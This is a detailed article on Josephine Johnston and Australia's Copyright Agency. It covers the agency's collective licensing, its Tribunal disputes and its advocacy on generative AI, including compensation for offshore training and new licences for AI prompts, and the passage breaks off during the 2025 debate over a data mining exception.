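# Josephine Johnston, Chief Executive of Australia's Copyright Agency

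## Legal career and appointment as chief executive, to February 2022

Josephine Johnston is a lawyer and the chief executive of the Copyright Agency, the Australian not-for-profit organisation that licenses the copying of text and images and passes the fees on to authors, artists and publishers. She took up the post on 7 February 2022. She is not the bioethicist Josephine Johnston, who also has a legal background in New Zealand.

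Her office matters to AI because AI involves a great deal of copying. Developers train models on very large amounts of text and images, and office workers paste published articles into AI tools. Australian law gives copyright owners the exclusive right to copy their works. The agency acts for more than 40,000 owners, so it can sell permission in bulk, and it campaigns against changes to the law that would make permission unnecessary. The Copyright Agency's *Directors' Report and Financial Report* (2025) states that AI "presents significant challenges for creators" and that the agency was developing licences in response. The agency's chair told members in an annual letter that guidance on AI was among their most common requests (Copyright Agency, 2025).

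### How the agency licenses works and pays their owners

The agency is a collecting society, which licenses many owners' works together, collects the fees and distributes them. Such societies exist because arranging each licence separately would cost too much. A teacher who wants thirty copies of a worksheet, for example, cannot sensibly track down its author and negotiate a fee of a few cents a page.

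Most of the agency's money comes from statutory licences, which are permissions written into law. The Copyright Act 1968 contains one for education and another for governments. Schools and universities may copy text and images without asking if they pay. Owners cannot refuse, but a school may still make its own deal with a publisher. If the two sides cannot agree on a price, the Copyright Tribunal sets it. The education licence is broad by foreign standards. According to the Copyright Agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), British schools may copy one chapter, one article or 5% of a work, while Australian schools may copy as much as does not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

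The law gives companies no such permission, so the agency sells them a voluntary collective licence that covers only the works of owners who have agreed to take part. Members can join just to receive statutory payments, or they can also authorise the agency to license their works to businesses. They remain free to sell the same rights directly. The AI permissions that the agency later added to its business licence also depend on owners' consent.

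School fees show how rough the system is in practice. The agency and the Copyright Advisory Group, which negotiates for nearly all Australian schools, have agreed on a flat fee of $13 per student per year (all sums here are in Australian dollars). What teachers copy affects only who gets the money, and the agency has limited data on that copying. The pandemic stopped surveys in schools in March 2020. For the 2025 payments, the agency combined teachers' answers to online questionnaires with older survey results, recently published textbooks and the holdings of school libraries. A year later, the Copyright Agency (2026) was still working with the schools and the Tribunal on a replacement for the surveys.

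In its worked figures for government licences, the Copyright Agency (2026) started with $6.90 million in fees, then deducted 14.9% for administration and 1.5% for its Cultural Fund, which pays for literary and artistic projects, leaving $5.77 million. It then divides each sector's money into pools by type of publication. For company licences, the Copyright Agency (2026) assigned 52% to newspaper and magazine publishers, 40% to a pool for books, journals, magazines and websites, and 8% to separate annual payments for writers and artists. Many authors receive their share only when a publisher passes it on. An author's payment is therefore based on estimated use, and some authors whose work people copy get nothing, as the agency conceded in its *Response to Discussion Paper* (2017), a submission to a government review.

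The agency dates from 1974 but did not receive its first licence fee, a cheque for $16.10, until July 1985. Johnston described the cheque in Books+Publishing's *Copyright Agency* (2025), a sponsored interview with the book trade's news service. She added that the agency had distributed more than $100 million the year before. This is consistent with its accounts, which record cash payments of $102.4 million in the year to June 2024 and $112.4 million in the year after. Education supplied $91.0 million of its $133.0 million revenue in 2024–25, which partly explains why its biggest fights before AI were with schools and universities.

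### From New Zealand to general counsel

The fullest account of Johnston's career is *Josephine Johnston*, an undated profile in the members' directory of Chief Executive Women, an Australian network of senior women. She qualified as a lawyer in New Zealand and worked in private practice, then practised public and administrative law at the Crown Solicitor's office. The Copyright Agency's *Annual Report 2020-21* (2022) lists an honours degree in law and experience advising the Crown "both as a barrister and solicitor". Public profiles of her do not give her university, the dates of her posts before 2016, or which Crown Solicitor's office employed her (New Zealand and several Australian states have one).

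She later worked in commercial law, first as a senior associate in the corporate and commercial team at Allens, a large Australian law firm, and then as deputy to the group general counsel of the pay-television company Foxtel. In these jobs she handled mergers, acquisitions and major commercial negotiations. She joined the Copyright Agency in 2016 as general counsel (its senior in-house lawyer) and company secretary (the officer responsible for the board's formal business). She completed a company directors' course in 2018, and by 2021 she was also running the human resources team.

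### Fair use and the advocacy fund

She arrived as a long-running debate over copyright exceptions was intensifying. In a 2016 review of intellectual property, the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, recommended an American-style "fair use" exception. Australian law lets people copy without payment for specific purposes, such as a student's research. Fair use replaces the list of purposes with a general test, under which any use may be free if a court finds it fair.

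The agency strongly opposed the idea. Kim Williams, then its chair, called the plan "a hit job on Australian creators" in a May 2017 newspaper article. He argued that large enterprises would pay little or nothing for material they were then licensing, and cited an estimate by PwC that fair use would cost Australia about $1 billion in economic output. Smartcopying, the schools' copyright advice service, answered in *Fair use and schools* that education ministers had repeatedly promised that collective licences would continue, and that fair use would only stop schools from paying for uses "that no one ever expected to be paid for".

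These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the licences could survive and still bring in less. A school has no reason to pay for a use that the law has made free. To indicate how much income could fall, the agency relied on the example of Canada, where educational institutions had cancelled their licences after a change in the law. In *Future Fund changes* (2018), a message to members, Adam Suckling, then the agency's chief executive, wrote that author and publisher revenues in Canada had "collapsed by 80 per cent". The directors' report for 2020–21 refers more cautiously to a collapse in "some licensing revenues". This narrower wording fits the agency's concern better, since licensing fees are only part of what authors and publishers earn.

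The government issued a consultation paper on copyright "modernisation" in March 2018. Screenrights (2018), the collecting society for broadcast material, described it as a search for areas of consensus. Fair use had still not become law when Johnston took over as chief executive.

Meanwhile, the agency's funding of its campaign had also become controversial. In April 2017 the Fairfax newspapers reported that the agency had built up $15 million since 2013 for advocacy and court cases, using fees for "orphan works", whose owners nobody can trace. The agency confirmed that the fund existed, according to Books+Publishing's *Copyright Agency confirms fund for advocacy, legal cases* (2017), and told Fairfax that it would cap the fund at $15 million and resume distributing the orphan works money to members. In *Australian Copyright Scandal Points to the Need for Greater Oversight*, the Canadian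 law professor Michael Geist (2017) accused the agency of diverting millions of dollars meant for authors, and saw a case for closer supervision of collecting societies generally.

Williams replied that a board would be guilty of "extreme negligence" if it did not provide for such a threat, and compared the $15 million with the nearly $465 million distributed over the same period. In its submission that September, the agency disputed the label "orphan works". It argued that much of the money was unpaid because survey records contained too little detail to identify owners, who might be traceable with better data. It also cited a survey in which about 95% of responding members said it was important for the agency to defend their income. This support is weaker than the figure suggests, because only 16% of recently paid members and 5% of the others responded, and the question did not ask whether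 they wanted unpaid royalties used for that purpose.

The agency spent $339,669 from the fund, a small fraction of the total, on publicity about the reform proposals in the three years to June 2017. Suckling announced a lower cap of $12 million in July 2018. In the two years to June 2021 the agency drew a further $4.75 million, of which about $3.6 million went on legal costs and the rest on computer systems and emergency help for creators during the pandemic. The balance had fallen to $6.56 million by June 2025. Since July 2022 the agency has also added unpaid allocations to the fees it distributes, according to its *Administration fees*. The agency used the fund more for litigation than for lobbying, which supports its case but does not answer Geist's objection that the money was meant for authors.

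The board created the fund three years before Johnston arrived, and Williams and Suckling defended it in public. No available record shows her taking part in that defence or in the public campaign against fair use.

### The Tribunal cases

The agency's largest legal dispute while she was general counsel was with the universities. Their agreement with the agency, worth $32.5 million a year, expired at the end of 2018 with no replacement, and the agency asked the Copyright Tribunal to set the fee. The universities kept paying the old amount in the meantime, half of it into a holding account. The Tribunal heard the case over thirteen days in September 2020 and decided it twenty months later.

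The Copyright Tribunal's *Copyright Agency Limited v University of Adelaide [2022] ACopyT 2* (2022), decided in May 2022, shows how far apart the two sides were. The agency wanted to start from the old $32.5 million, with adjustments on top. The universities proposed $10 million. They took the page rates that the Tribunal had set in 1999 and adjusted them for inflation. They also argued that a text on a digital reading list should count as reaching only 20% of the students in a course, rather than all of them as before, because many never open it.

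Justice Nye Perram, who decided the case, preferred the universities' method. Perram reasoned that the old fee was a compromise between parties who disagreed about the licence's value, and was not tied to any measure of copying. But the judge rejected the 20% figure, because a university gains from having a text available online whether or not students click on it, and because the law gives copyright owners a right over making a text available as well as over sending it. Perram accepted that many students never do their readings, and settled on 75%.

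| Step | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Photocopies | 36.2 million pages at 7.6 cents | $2.75 million |
| Digital copies | 244.3 million pages at 9.3 cents | $22.72 million |
| Running total | | $25.47 million |
| Extra 38% | Collection costs, copying the surveys missed, artistic and whole works | $35.15 million |
| Final figure | Small reduction for university staff's unpaid work on journals | $35.1 million |

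The 38% came from the universities' own estimate, which they had rounded up from $7.24 million to $10 million to cover such extras. Perram applied the same percentage to a much larger base, which added almost $10 million.

The agency told members this was "an excellent outcome", but the universities sought judicial review within weeks, and the parties settled in February 2023. According to the Copyright Agency's *Licence fees from universities* (2023), the universities owed $31 million a year for 2019 to 2022, $28.5 million a year for 2023 and 2024, and $27.5 million a year for 2025 and 2026. The agency avoided a 69% cut but accepted fees up to 15% below the $32.5 million a year the universities had been paying before the case began.

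The agency fared worse against the media monitoring companies Isentia and Meltwater, which supply clients with press coverage. In October 2021 the Tribunal found the agency's proposed licences unreasonable and ordered terms close to those the companies wanted, according to the lawyers Timothy Webb and Teng (2022) in *Copyright licensing 01*. The agency challenged that decision and lost in September 2022. The Federal Court of Australia's *Copyright Agency Limited v Isentia Pty Ltd [2022] FCAFC 163* (2022) established that limits in the agency's agreements with publishers do not restrict the Tribunal's power to grant a licence or set its terms, so owners who join a voluntary scheme cannot count on controlling its price.

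Johnston was the agency's senior in-house lawyer throughout the hearings in both cases. Her role in them is harder to establish. The universities decision lists the agency's barristers and its outside solicitors, Banki Haddock Fiora, and mentions evidence from Suckling, but does not name her.

### The appointment

The Copyright Agency (2021) announced on 8 December 2021 that Johnston would be its next chief executive, after what it called a competitive search. Kate Harrison, who had succeeded Williams as chair, cited Johnston's years in commercial and legal roles at major media and content organisations. Johnston was an internal appointment, whereas her predecessor, Suckling, had come from News Corp Australia, where he ran policy and corporate affairs, according to Mediaweek's *Adam Suckling joins Copyright Agency as chief executive* (2015). He left after six years as chief executive.

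In her statement, Johnston looked forward to the agency continuing to "evolve to a digital future". She said one of her first priorities was to engage with the education sector and other customers to understand their needs better. She had good reason to do so then, because the universities decision was still pending, the agreement with schools was due to expire at the end of 2022, and the agency had asked the Tribunal the previous May to help replace the school surveys. Neither she nor Harrison mentioned AI; OpenAI released ChatGPT almost a year later.

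## Generative AI reaches the agency, 2022 to mid-2025

Johnston spent much of her first year on disputes she had inherited, including the universities case. The agency's lobbying also focused on older themes. *Advocacy*, its public list of submissions, has five entries from February 2022 to March 2023, on subjects such as cultural policy, copyright enforcement and Indigenous art, and none has AI in its title. Of the thirteen entries from July 2023 to November 2024, seven were submissions to inquiries wholly or partly about AI.

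In March 2023 Johnston announced two new executives. Anne Milne came from a Sydney health district to run corporate services. Arthur Baker, who headed Oxford University Press in Australia and sat on the agency's board, became director of strategy and innovation. The announcement quoted Johnston on "a rapidly changing environment for the creation and use of content" (Copyright Agency, 2023). She may have had ChatGPT in mind, which had been public for almost four months, but she did not mention AI. Libby Baulch ran policy and government relations. The agency's statements on AI from the next two years are mostly unsigned, so they reflect the agency's position under Johnston but not necessarily her own wording.

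### The first submissions on AI

The agency made two submissions on AI in July 2023, one to a parliamentary committee studying generative AI in education and another to the Department of Industry, which was consulting on "safe and responsible AI". None of the department's 20 questions was explicitly about copyright, according to the Copyright Agency's *Department of Industry seeking views on AI* (2023). The agency told members they could raise the subject anyway and offered to help.

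That November the Copyright Agency (2023) published a list of what it wanted from Australian governments. It asked them to require AI developers to disclose the content they use, and to require anyone publishing AI-generated content to say so. It also asked them to encourage licensing, pay creators fairly when building their own AI tools, and resist lobbying to weaken copyright. The last item proposed that companies offering AI services in Australia be required to compensate Australian creators and publishers for unlicensed content used to develop those services, though the agency did not explain how.

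In December 2023 the Attorney-General's Department set up the Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG) to consult interested parties. More than 60 organisations joined, including technology companies, libraries and schools. The Copyright Agency is a member and sits on the steering committee.

### The 2024 submissions

The Senate created a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024, and the agency made a submission in May. It welcomed AI's potential to raise productivity and give creators new licensing income. But it disagreed with the Schools and TAFE Copyright Advisory Group, its usual counterpart in fee negotiations, which had told the committee that the lack of an American-style fair use exception hindered AI development in Australia. The agency replied that developers already had plenty of content they could lawfully use, some of it under licence.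 It added that Britain had rejected a broad exception, that Japan was considering narrowing its own, and that American developers faced more than 24 copyright cases.

The agency made a similar case that month to the competition regulator, the ACCC. Its *Submission to ACCC Digital Platform Services Inquiry* (2024) answered the technology companies' arguments one by one. The companies argued, for example, that training a model is like reading a book. The agency replied that training draws on the way a writer expresses facts and ideas, which copyright protects. The companies also argued that licensing is not viable, and the agency responded by citing OpenAI's deals with news companies and a US$23 million deal by the scholarly publisher Wiley. These deals show that large owners can license their works for AI, but they are weak evidence about an author with two or three titles. The agency relied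 on collective licensing for such authors, arguing that small payments from many sources could add up, though it gave no estimate of the total. It asked the regulator to recommend that the government promote legitimately sourced content and require developers to be open about their sources, including by crediting them in AI outputs.

In June 2024 the agency made a submission to a House of Representatives inquiry into digital technology at work. The inquiry later recommended requiring developers to show that they had obtained their data lawfully, according to the Australian Writers' Guild's *AWG welcomes recommendation from Digital Workplaces Inquiry*.

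The government's September 2024 proposals for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk AI included a similar requirement that developers obtain data legally, disclose where it came from, and address the use of Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. The Copyright Agency (2024) welcomed the proposals. By then it had settled on the position that Parliament should leave the Copyright Act unchanged, because the Act already suited ethical AI development in Australia, and pass a separate law to compensate Australians for the use of their work in training AI overseas.

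### The Senate committee's findings

The Senate committee's final report, published on 26 November 2024, dealt with creative work in one chapter, *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*. The evidence on jobs was mostly about what people expected to happen. In a Writers' Guild survey, 94% of respondents thought AI would harm their livelihoods, and 82% of music creators in another survey said it might end their ability to make a living from music. These figures came from organisations campaigning on the issue. A survey for Creative Australia, the government's arts agency, was less bleak, with 43% of composers and 29% of writers expecting AI to increase their own opportunities to earn. Even so, the committee concluded that no part of the workforce was more acutely at risk than the creative industries.

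It had firmer evidence about copying. A Google executive acknowledged that the company trained its models on copyright works without permission or payment, and argued that leaving them out would produce biased or ignorant models. Amazon would not disclose its sources. Meta said it had used too much data to know which of it was protected by copyright. Authors were suing Meta in the United States over a database of pirated books that included up to 18,000 Australian works.

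The committee called this "theft", but was less certain about the law. If the copying "is not already unlawful, then it should be", it wrote. Three of its recommendations concerned copyright:

- Recommendation 8: continue consulting creators through CAIRG on solutions to the "unprecedented theft of their work".
- Recommendation 9: require developers to disclose the copyright works in their training data, and to license and pay for them.
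- Recommendation 10: urgently consult on a way to pay creators for commercial AI outputs that depend on their works.

Two opposition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, supported the last of these. On disclosure, their *Dissenting report* only urged developers to be open about the works they used.

The Copyright Agency (2024) welcomed the report the next day and told members that the recommendations "align with the position" it had been putting to the government. They did align on disclosure and licensing, but the agency overstated the match on offshore training. The committee did not recommend the new law the agency wanted. Recommendation 10 was for more consultation about payment for what AI systems produce, whereas the agency wanted payment for the works used to train them.

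The Australian Government (2026) replied after sixteen months and answered the three recommendations together. It pointed to its decision not to consider a text and data mining exception, and said it was consulting CAIRG on licensing, the copyright status of AI-generated material, and cheaper enforcement. It did not commit to payment for offshore training or to mandatory disclosure of training data, and said only that it might consult on other copyright issues later. The Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) reprinted the passage without comment. The law firm Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* describes the mandatory framework for copyright and AI that the Prime Minister announced that July.

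### The argument for an offshore compensation law

The Copyright Agency's proposal starts from the fact that copyright is territorial. Its *AI Q&A* explains that the law that applies generally depends on where the copying happened. Developers trained the best-known models mostly in the United States, so an Australian novelist whose book they copied there usually has no claim under Australian law.

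An Australian author could sue in America, but the developer could plead fair use there, and the courts had not settled whether fair use covers AI training. The agency counted about 50 American cases by September 2025. That month Anthropic agreed to a proposed US$1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, but it covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, according to the Copyright Agency's *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025). An Australian author whose publisher had never registered the book would get nothing from it.

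However, the finished models are sold in Australia, where Parliament can regulate them. The agency therefore wanted the new law to apply when a company uses an overseas-trained model in products or services available in Australia. The Copyright Agency's *PC TDM exception Q&A* describes a compensation scheme separate from the Copyright Act. Keeping the scheme separate also has a tactical advantage, because a bill to amend the Act would give technology companies an opening to seek exceptions.

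The proposal has an attractive logic, but the agency's statements of 2023 and 2024 leave most of the design open.

Under the 2023 version, companies that offer AI services in Australia would pay. Many of these are local businesses that rent a model from OpenAI or Google and copied nothing themselves. Charging the original developer would be fairer but harder to enforce. The agency answered the complaint that licensing burdens small developers by saying that they already pay for hardware, software and data centres. That argument works for a company that chooses its own training data, but less well for one that buys a finished model.

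A levy on AI products could also face a constitutional challenge, although careful drafting should avoid it. Australia once tried to compensate the music industry for home taping with a levy on blank cassettes, paid to a collecting society. In *Australian Tape Manufacturers Association v Commonwealth* (1993), the High Court held that the levy was a tax and struck it down because the Constitution requires Parliament to put taxes in separate legislation.

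The agency did not propose a rate. The Australian Society of Authors (2025) later suggested a mandatory code that would make disclosure and continuing payments a condition of doing business in Australia, but did not set an amount either. A share of Australian revenue is probably the simplest basis for payment. For illustration, a 1% levy on $1 billion of sales would raise $10 million, or $250 for each of the agency's 40,000 members before costs. The agency already distributes about eleven times that amount each year. A much higher rate would matter more to authors and meet much more resistance. Parliament would also have to decide whether developers could deduct payments they had already made to some publishers.

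In its submission to the competition regulator, the agency had mentioned a scheme like the news media bargaining code, a 2021 law designed to make large platforms negotiate payments to news publishers. Parliament would not have to set a rate under such a scheme. But bargaining suits a few large publishers better than thousands of authors, unless a collecting society bargains on the authors' behalf.

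Dividing the money fairly requires a record of which works each developer used, and Meta had told the Senate that documenting individual items was infeasible. The Productivity Commission also recognised that identifying the owners of material from across the open web is costly, according to Ashurst's *AI and Copyright*. Book authors might be able to prove use because some pirated book collections are searchable, but bloggers and illustrators would have more trouble. Without compulsory disclosure, the agency would have to estimate use, much as it does for schools, and some people whose work developers copied would miss out. Disclosure is therefore the more urgent of the agency's two demands.

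A payment for Australians alone would be hard to defend under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, if it counted as copyright protection, because the Convention generally requires each country to protect foreign authors as it protects its own. Australia's public lending right is a precedent: it compensates Australian authors and publishers for library copies of their books and sits outside copyright law. But the precedent is limited, because the Convention gives authors a right over copying and none over library lending. The agency's best reply is that the scheme would not be copyright protection, because it would compensate for copying that Australian copyright does not cover. Opening the scheme to foreign authors would remove the problem but reduce each Australian's share.

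Trade law raises a similar difficulty. Australia's free trade agreement with the United States limits discrimination against American service suppliers, and a charge only on models trained overseas would fall mainly on American companies. A charge on all unlicensed training, wherever it took place, would be less likely to breach the agreement.

A more basic objection is that the training may have been lawful where it happened. If American courts accept the fair use defence, Australia would be charging companies for something they were entitled to do. The agency's wording partly avoids this objection because it depends on the absence of permission and payment, not on a breach of copyright. Whether selling the product in Australia justifies the charge is then more a political judgement than a legal one.

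Industry groups also object to licensing schemes imposed by law. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2025) argued that they would disrupt the licensing market and deter investment. This argument is weaker against payment for past training, since developers can no longer negotiate permission in advance. It is stronger for future models, because a company that must pay a levy anyway has less reason to seek a licence. Google's warning about gaps in training data hardly applies to the proposal, which would let developers keep using the works.

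By May 2026 the agency was asking for "a law or mechanism", a looser formula than the "new law" of 2024.

### Johnston's own position in 2025

Johnston discussed AI in the sponsored interview with Books+Publishing before the 2025 Australian Book Industry Awards. She brought it up in four of her nine answers, including her response to a question about the biggest challenge facing copyright owners "aside from" generative AI.

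Johnston said generative AI had "exploited countless creators and their works", and repeated the request for a law on offshore training. But she thought the publicity about American models had obscured the position in Australia, which she said had "a world-class copyright system" that already allowed legal and fair use of content for AI. She saw the challenge as stopping multinational companies from weakening that system. Both points were part of the agency's existing position, but she put more emphasis on the domestic one.

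Her confidence in the existing law is reasonable on the question of permission, because anyone who copies a protected book in Australia to train a model generally needs a licence, which the owner can sell. The law is less useful to owners trying to find out whether their work was copied, so the agency kept asking for compulsory disclosure.

Johnston was also more optimistic about AI than one might expect from the agency's campaign. She said many people saw it as a threat, but there were "opportunities for licensing for fair and ethical AI-related activity". She advised publishers to check that their contracts were not so broad that they gave away this licensing income. She expected that over the next five years the book industry would learn to live with generative AI and benefit from it. The agency was about to extend its business licence to cover staff at licensed businesses who put published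 material into AI tools, a change she called "just the first step".

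## Licences for AI uses, 2025 and 2026

The agency's first AI licence covers only one of four ways a company can use published work with AI tools. Each use involves different copying.

| Use | What gets copied | The agency's licence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | One article or extract, which a worker pastes or uploads into an AI tool | News since May 2025, selected other works since June 2026 |
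| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | A collection of works, which the tool searches for passages to use in its answers | None yet; members consulted |
| Fine-tuning | A small, often specialised set of works, for further training of an existing model | None yet; members consulted |
| Training from the start | A vast amount of text or images, for building a new model | None yet; members consulted |

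In the first two, the work generally stays outside the model, so a company can delete it when a licence ends. Removing a book's influence from a trained model is much harder, so an owner might reasonably agree to RAG but refuse training.

### The business licence

The Copyright Agency's *Extension to Annual Business Licence for news media content in prompts* (2025) is dated 21 May 2025. In a sponsored essay for Books+Publishing a year later, Johnston dated the change to June. She may have meant the launch to businesses on 24 June, which the Copyright Agency's *Pioneering copyright licence mitigates AI risk flying under the radar* (2025) describes. The licence included articles from the publishers ACM, News Corp, Nine and West Australian Newspapers. In the launch statement, Johnston said that copyright compliance "sustains the publishing ecosystem" as well as managing legal risk.

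Staff of licensed companies could already read an article and write a summary of it for their managers. The extension lets them have an AI tool write the summary. The Copyright Agency attached several conditions:

- The company must take steps to stop the tool's supplier from capturing the material.
- Staff may use one article from a journal issue, or one chapter or 10% of a book.
- The licence cannot replace an available subscription.
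- It does not cover material containing Indigenous cultural or intellectual property.
- It does not allow training, text and data mining, products for sale, or datasets for "augmenting" AI tools.

The ban on datasets appears to rule out RAG. The original conditions also limited copying and sharing to the licensed business, but the June launch allowed companies to use their websites and social media to post AI outputs based on news articles.

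The second extension took effect in June 2026, according to the Copyright Agency's *Business Licence* page, which describes the added material as "selected other content from Australia and overseas". The agency's *Copyright Licence for Businesses* specifies journals, books and trade publications. Because only selected content is covered, a company cannot assume that it may upload every book it may photocopy. The business licence excludes some publishers altogether, including Lawyerly Media and Capital Brief, according to the agency's *Excluded Works*.

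The Copyright Agency's *Managing participation in Annual Business Licence extension* explains that most members' existing permissions already covered the licence's extension to AI, though they could opt out. An owner who had authorised business licensing and did nothing would therefore usually be included. The scheme is voluntary, but these members have to notice the change and opt out if they don't want to take part.

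The agency justified the extension with market research. In a 2025 survey, it found that nearly two in three white-collar workers had used generative AI for work (Copyright Agency, 2025). On its sales page, it adds that 59%, presumably of those who use the tools, paste news items into prompts. These figures show that the copying is common but are weak evidence of how much companies will pay for permission.

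Income from the AI rights seems small so far. In 2024–25, mostly before the extension, the Copyright Agency had 896 existing business clients worth $7.25 million and 69 new ones worth about $410,000. The Copyright Agency's *Annual Licence Fees from Businesses* (2026) records $8.9 million in annual licence fees to March 2026, including fees for AI prompts. The two totals may not cover the same clients, so the difference between them does not measure AI income. A better guide is the share for newspaper and magazine publishers, which the agency raised from 49% to 52% to reflect the new rights. Three percentage points of the $8.19 million left after deductions is about $246,000, or 0.2% of the agency's annual revenue. This is only a rough guide, because it measures how the agency divided the money, not what companies paid for AI.

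### The 2026 consultation

On 30 March 2026, the Copyright Agency (2026) began consulting members about RAG, fine-tuning and training. The consultation covered companies building tools for their own staff as well as developers selling AI products. In May the agency said it would next seek expressions of interest, in which members could indicate which AI activities they might accept, which works they would include and what safeguards they wanted. Responding would not commit them to anything, and they could still sell the same rights directly.

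The Copyright Agency's proposed safeguards include lawful access to the works, openness about how licensees use them, and limits on outputs that compete with members' own products. Its earlier *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) listed considerations that included whether a project relies on a model trained offshore on Australian work without compensation. That consideration is more awkward, because members who insisted on avoiding such models would probably rule out most of the AI tools that Australian companies use.

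The biggest missing detail is payment. The agency promised that payment would be fair, but had not announced the price, whether fees would be flat or per use, or how authors and publishers would split the money. By early December 2026, it had not published results from the expressions of interest.

Britain and the United States provide models. In March 2026 Britain's Publishers Licensing Society began inviting publishers to opt in to a collective licence for generative AI, which it had developed with the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) and the authors' collecting society. The Australian prompt extension, by contrast, relied mainly on permissions that members had already given. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center has an annual company licence with AI rights and a separate licence for training AI systems. The Australian business licence resembles the annual licence, but the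 agency has no equivalent of the training licence.

The agency and the CLA also exchange rights, and on 3 June 2026 they updated their agreement to cover workplace prompts, according to the Copyright Agency (2026). Each can now license works from the other's country for this use if the owners have authorised it.

### An example: a law firm's research tool

Suppose a law firm wants an AI tool to search 5,000 journal articles. The firm or its software supplier first copies the articles into a searchable database. When a lawyer asks about liability for a defective building, the tool finds a relevant article, copies passages from it into the prompt and uses them to write an answer.

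Whoever builds the store needs permission, whether that is the firm or a supplier selling access to a ready-made one. For a journal article, permission often has to come from the publisher, because many authors sign over their copyright. The agency's present licence would let a lawyer upload a single article from a participating journal, but not build the store. Australian law also has an exception for lawyers giving professional advice, which might cover one article for one client but would be difficult to apply to a permanent store.

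Whoever builds the store would pay the agency, and a supplier would presumably pass the cost on to the firm. If the fee were $20,000 a year, the agency would deduct 16.4% for administration and its Cultural Fund, leaving $16,720. The deductions are the agency's current ones for business licences, but the other figures in this example are invented. An equal split would give each article $3.34. If the agency paid by use instead, and this article accounted for 20 of the tool's 10,000 retrievals that year, the article would earn $33.44. An author entitled to half would receive $16.72, and an author whose contract gave the publisher everything would receive nothing.

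Payment by use is more realistic here than in schools, because software can count retrievals. Law firms would want to keep their queries confidential, but they could report totals for each article without revealing what anyone asked.

### Schools, universities and governments

A government legal service could build the same collection without asking the owners, because the statutory licence covers any government use in exchange for fair compensation. The Copyright Agency's *Statutory licences for education and government and AI-related activities* (2024) gives nearly the same example. It also describes a teacher who puts a textbook page into a prompt and asks for three quiz questions. The education licence covers that too, provided the use is solely educational and the AI supplier does not capture the page. The University of Newcastle's *Potential use under the educational statutory licence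 (S113P)* more cautiously tells staff that the licence could "potentially" cover some AI uses, usually within a limit of one chapter or 10% of a work.

These licences involve much more money than the business licence. The Copyright Agency's *Annual Licence Fees from Schools* (2026) records $54 million invoiced for 2026, and universities owe another $27.5 million for the year. The two sides agreed on the basis for these fees when few or no teachers were using generative AI. The agency said in 2024 that its next negotiations would cover AI, and it began discussing AI with education and government representatives in 2024–25.

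Kate Harrison, the agency's chair, told members in October 2025 that the agency would renegotiate the schools and universities agreements in 2026. The agency's *Collective licensing for AI* (May 2026) still described the AI uses as "under discussion". No new agreement with either sector was public by early December, although the schools agreement was due to end that month and the university fees were fixed only to the end of the year.

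The agency can argue that AI is an additional use with its own value. Schools can reply that a teacher who generates a quiz may no longer copy a published one, so total copying could fall. Better data would help settle the question, but a recent trial of new ways to record what teachers copy, on paper and electronically, covered only seven schools.

### Does collective licensing give small owners bargaining strength?

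Johnston argued in her 2026 essay that collective licensing lets publishers and creators "act with scale" and "negotiate from a position of strength". The point about scale is convincing, since a law firm will not negotiate with thousands of authors one by one. The agency already has nearly 1,000 business clients. Its annual licence also includes an indemnity for many works the agency does not represent, which a single author could not offer.

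Strength is harder to show because it depends on what the buyer loses by refusing. Companies with compliance departments have something to lose. The Copyright Agency's *Copyright Governance Guide 2026* (2026) advises them that uploading other people's work into AI tools usually requires a licence or permission. The law firm MinterEllison's *Contentious AI* notes that copyright owners are already seeking fees for such uploads, and suggests that businesses find out which tools their staff use and whether they need a licence. But enforcement is difficult because the agency, which monitors company websites for unlicensed news articles, normally can't see employees' prompts.

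For now, Johnston's argument applies better to companies that use AI than to companies that train it, because AI developers have even less reason to pay. In its December 2025 submission, the Copyright Agency acknowledged that developers may lack an incentive to buy a licence if nobody can see what they copied and they consider the legal risk small. APRA AMCOS, the music collecting society, told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. The Copyright Agency did meet two potential customers in 2025, the Australian start-ups Sovereign Australia AI and Maincode, which had committed to paying for content.

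The Copyright Tribunal can set the terms of a voluntary licence, as it did for the media monitoring companies, so even an organised group of copyright owners cannot always insist on its price.

Large publishers can also sell their own collections directly. The agency says collective licences complement these deals, and the participation of News Corp and Nine in the prompt licence supports that. But it also told the government that a voluntary licence can become unviable if too many owners withdraw. Small owners therefore get some of their bargaining power from large ones, which have good alternatives and can leave the scheme.

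The payments are also small. In April 2026 the business licence pool for books, journals, magazines and websites came to about $3.3 million. The agency divided this among roughly 21,300 titles, paying five times the basic rate for those with evidence of business use. The basic rate was therefore less than $155 per title, and it covered all kinds of workplace copying for a year. The 7% for individual writers would come to about $70 each if it were divided among as many people as received the agency's 2025 writers' payment. The payments may still be worthwhile, since members do no extra work for them.

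Authors have a more serious problem when a publisher controls the rights, because the publisher may decide on AI licensing. They may also struggle to find out what they are owed. In the 2024–25 distribution of school fees, about $22.5 million went to books for which the agency had no registered split between publisher and author. It did not know how much of that money publishers passed on. Authors can ask the agency to register their shares and pay them directly, but this does not let them veto AI uses if they have already signed the rights away.

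The agency is a not-for-profit, but it has its own interest in the outcome. Deductions from licence fees pay for its staff and systems, and a growing AI market would strengthen its case for existing. In December 2025 it said it knew of no "market failure" in AI licensing, a statement that suited its interests because it sells licences and opposes changes to the law. By May 2026 it was more cautious. In a submission on cultural policy, it described licensing solutions as "still emerging" and asked the government for temporary financial support for creators while those solutions developed.

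## The dispute over copyright law and AI training, August 2025 to December 2026

Johnston had said in 2025 that the challenge was to stop multinational companies from weakening Australian copyright law. On 5 August that year, the Productivity Commission's interim report on data and digital technology asked for comments on a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy works for computer analysis, including AI training, without permission or payment. According to *Copyright and AI*, by the lawyers Milicevic and Giles (2025), the Commission also offered the alternatives of leaving the law alone or making licensing easier, perhaps through collecting societies.

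Supporters of such exceptions argue that a computer searching text for patterns does not use the text as a reader would. The Australian Law Reform Commission noted this view in 2013, when it recommended a fair use exception that would have covered data mining.

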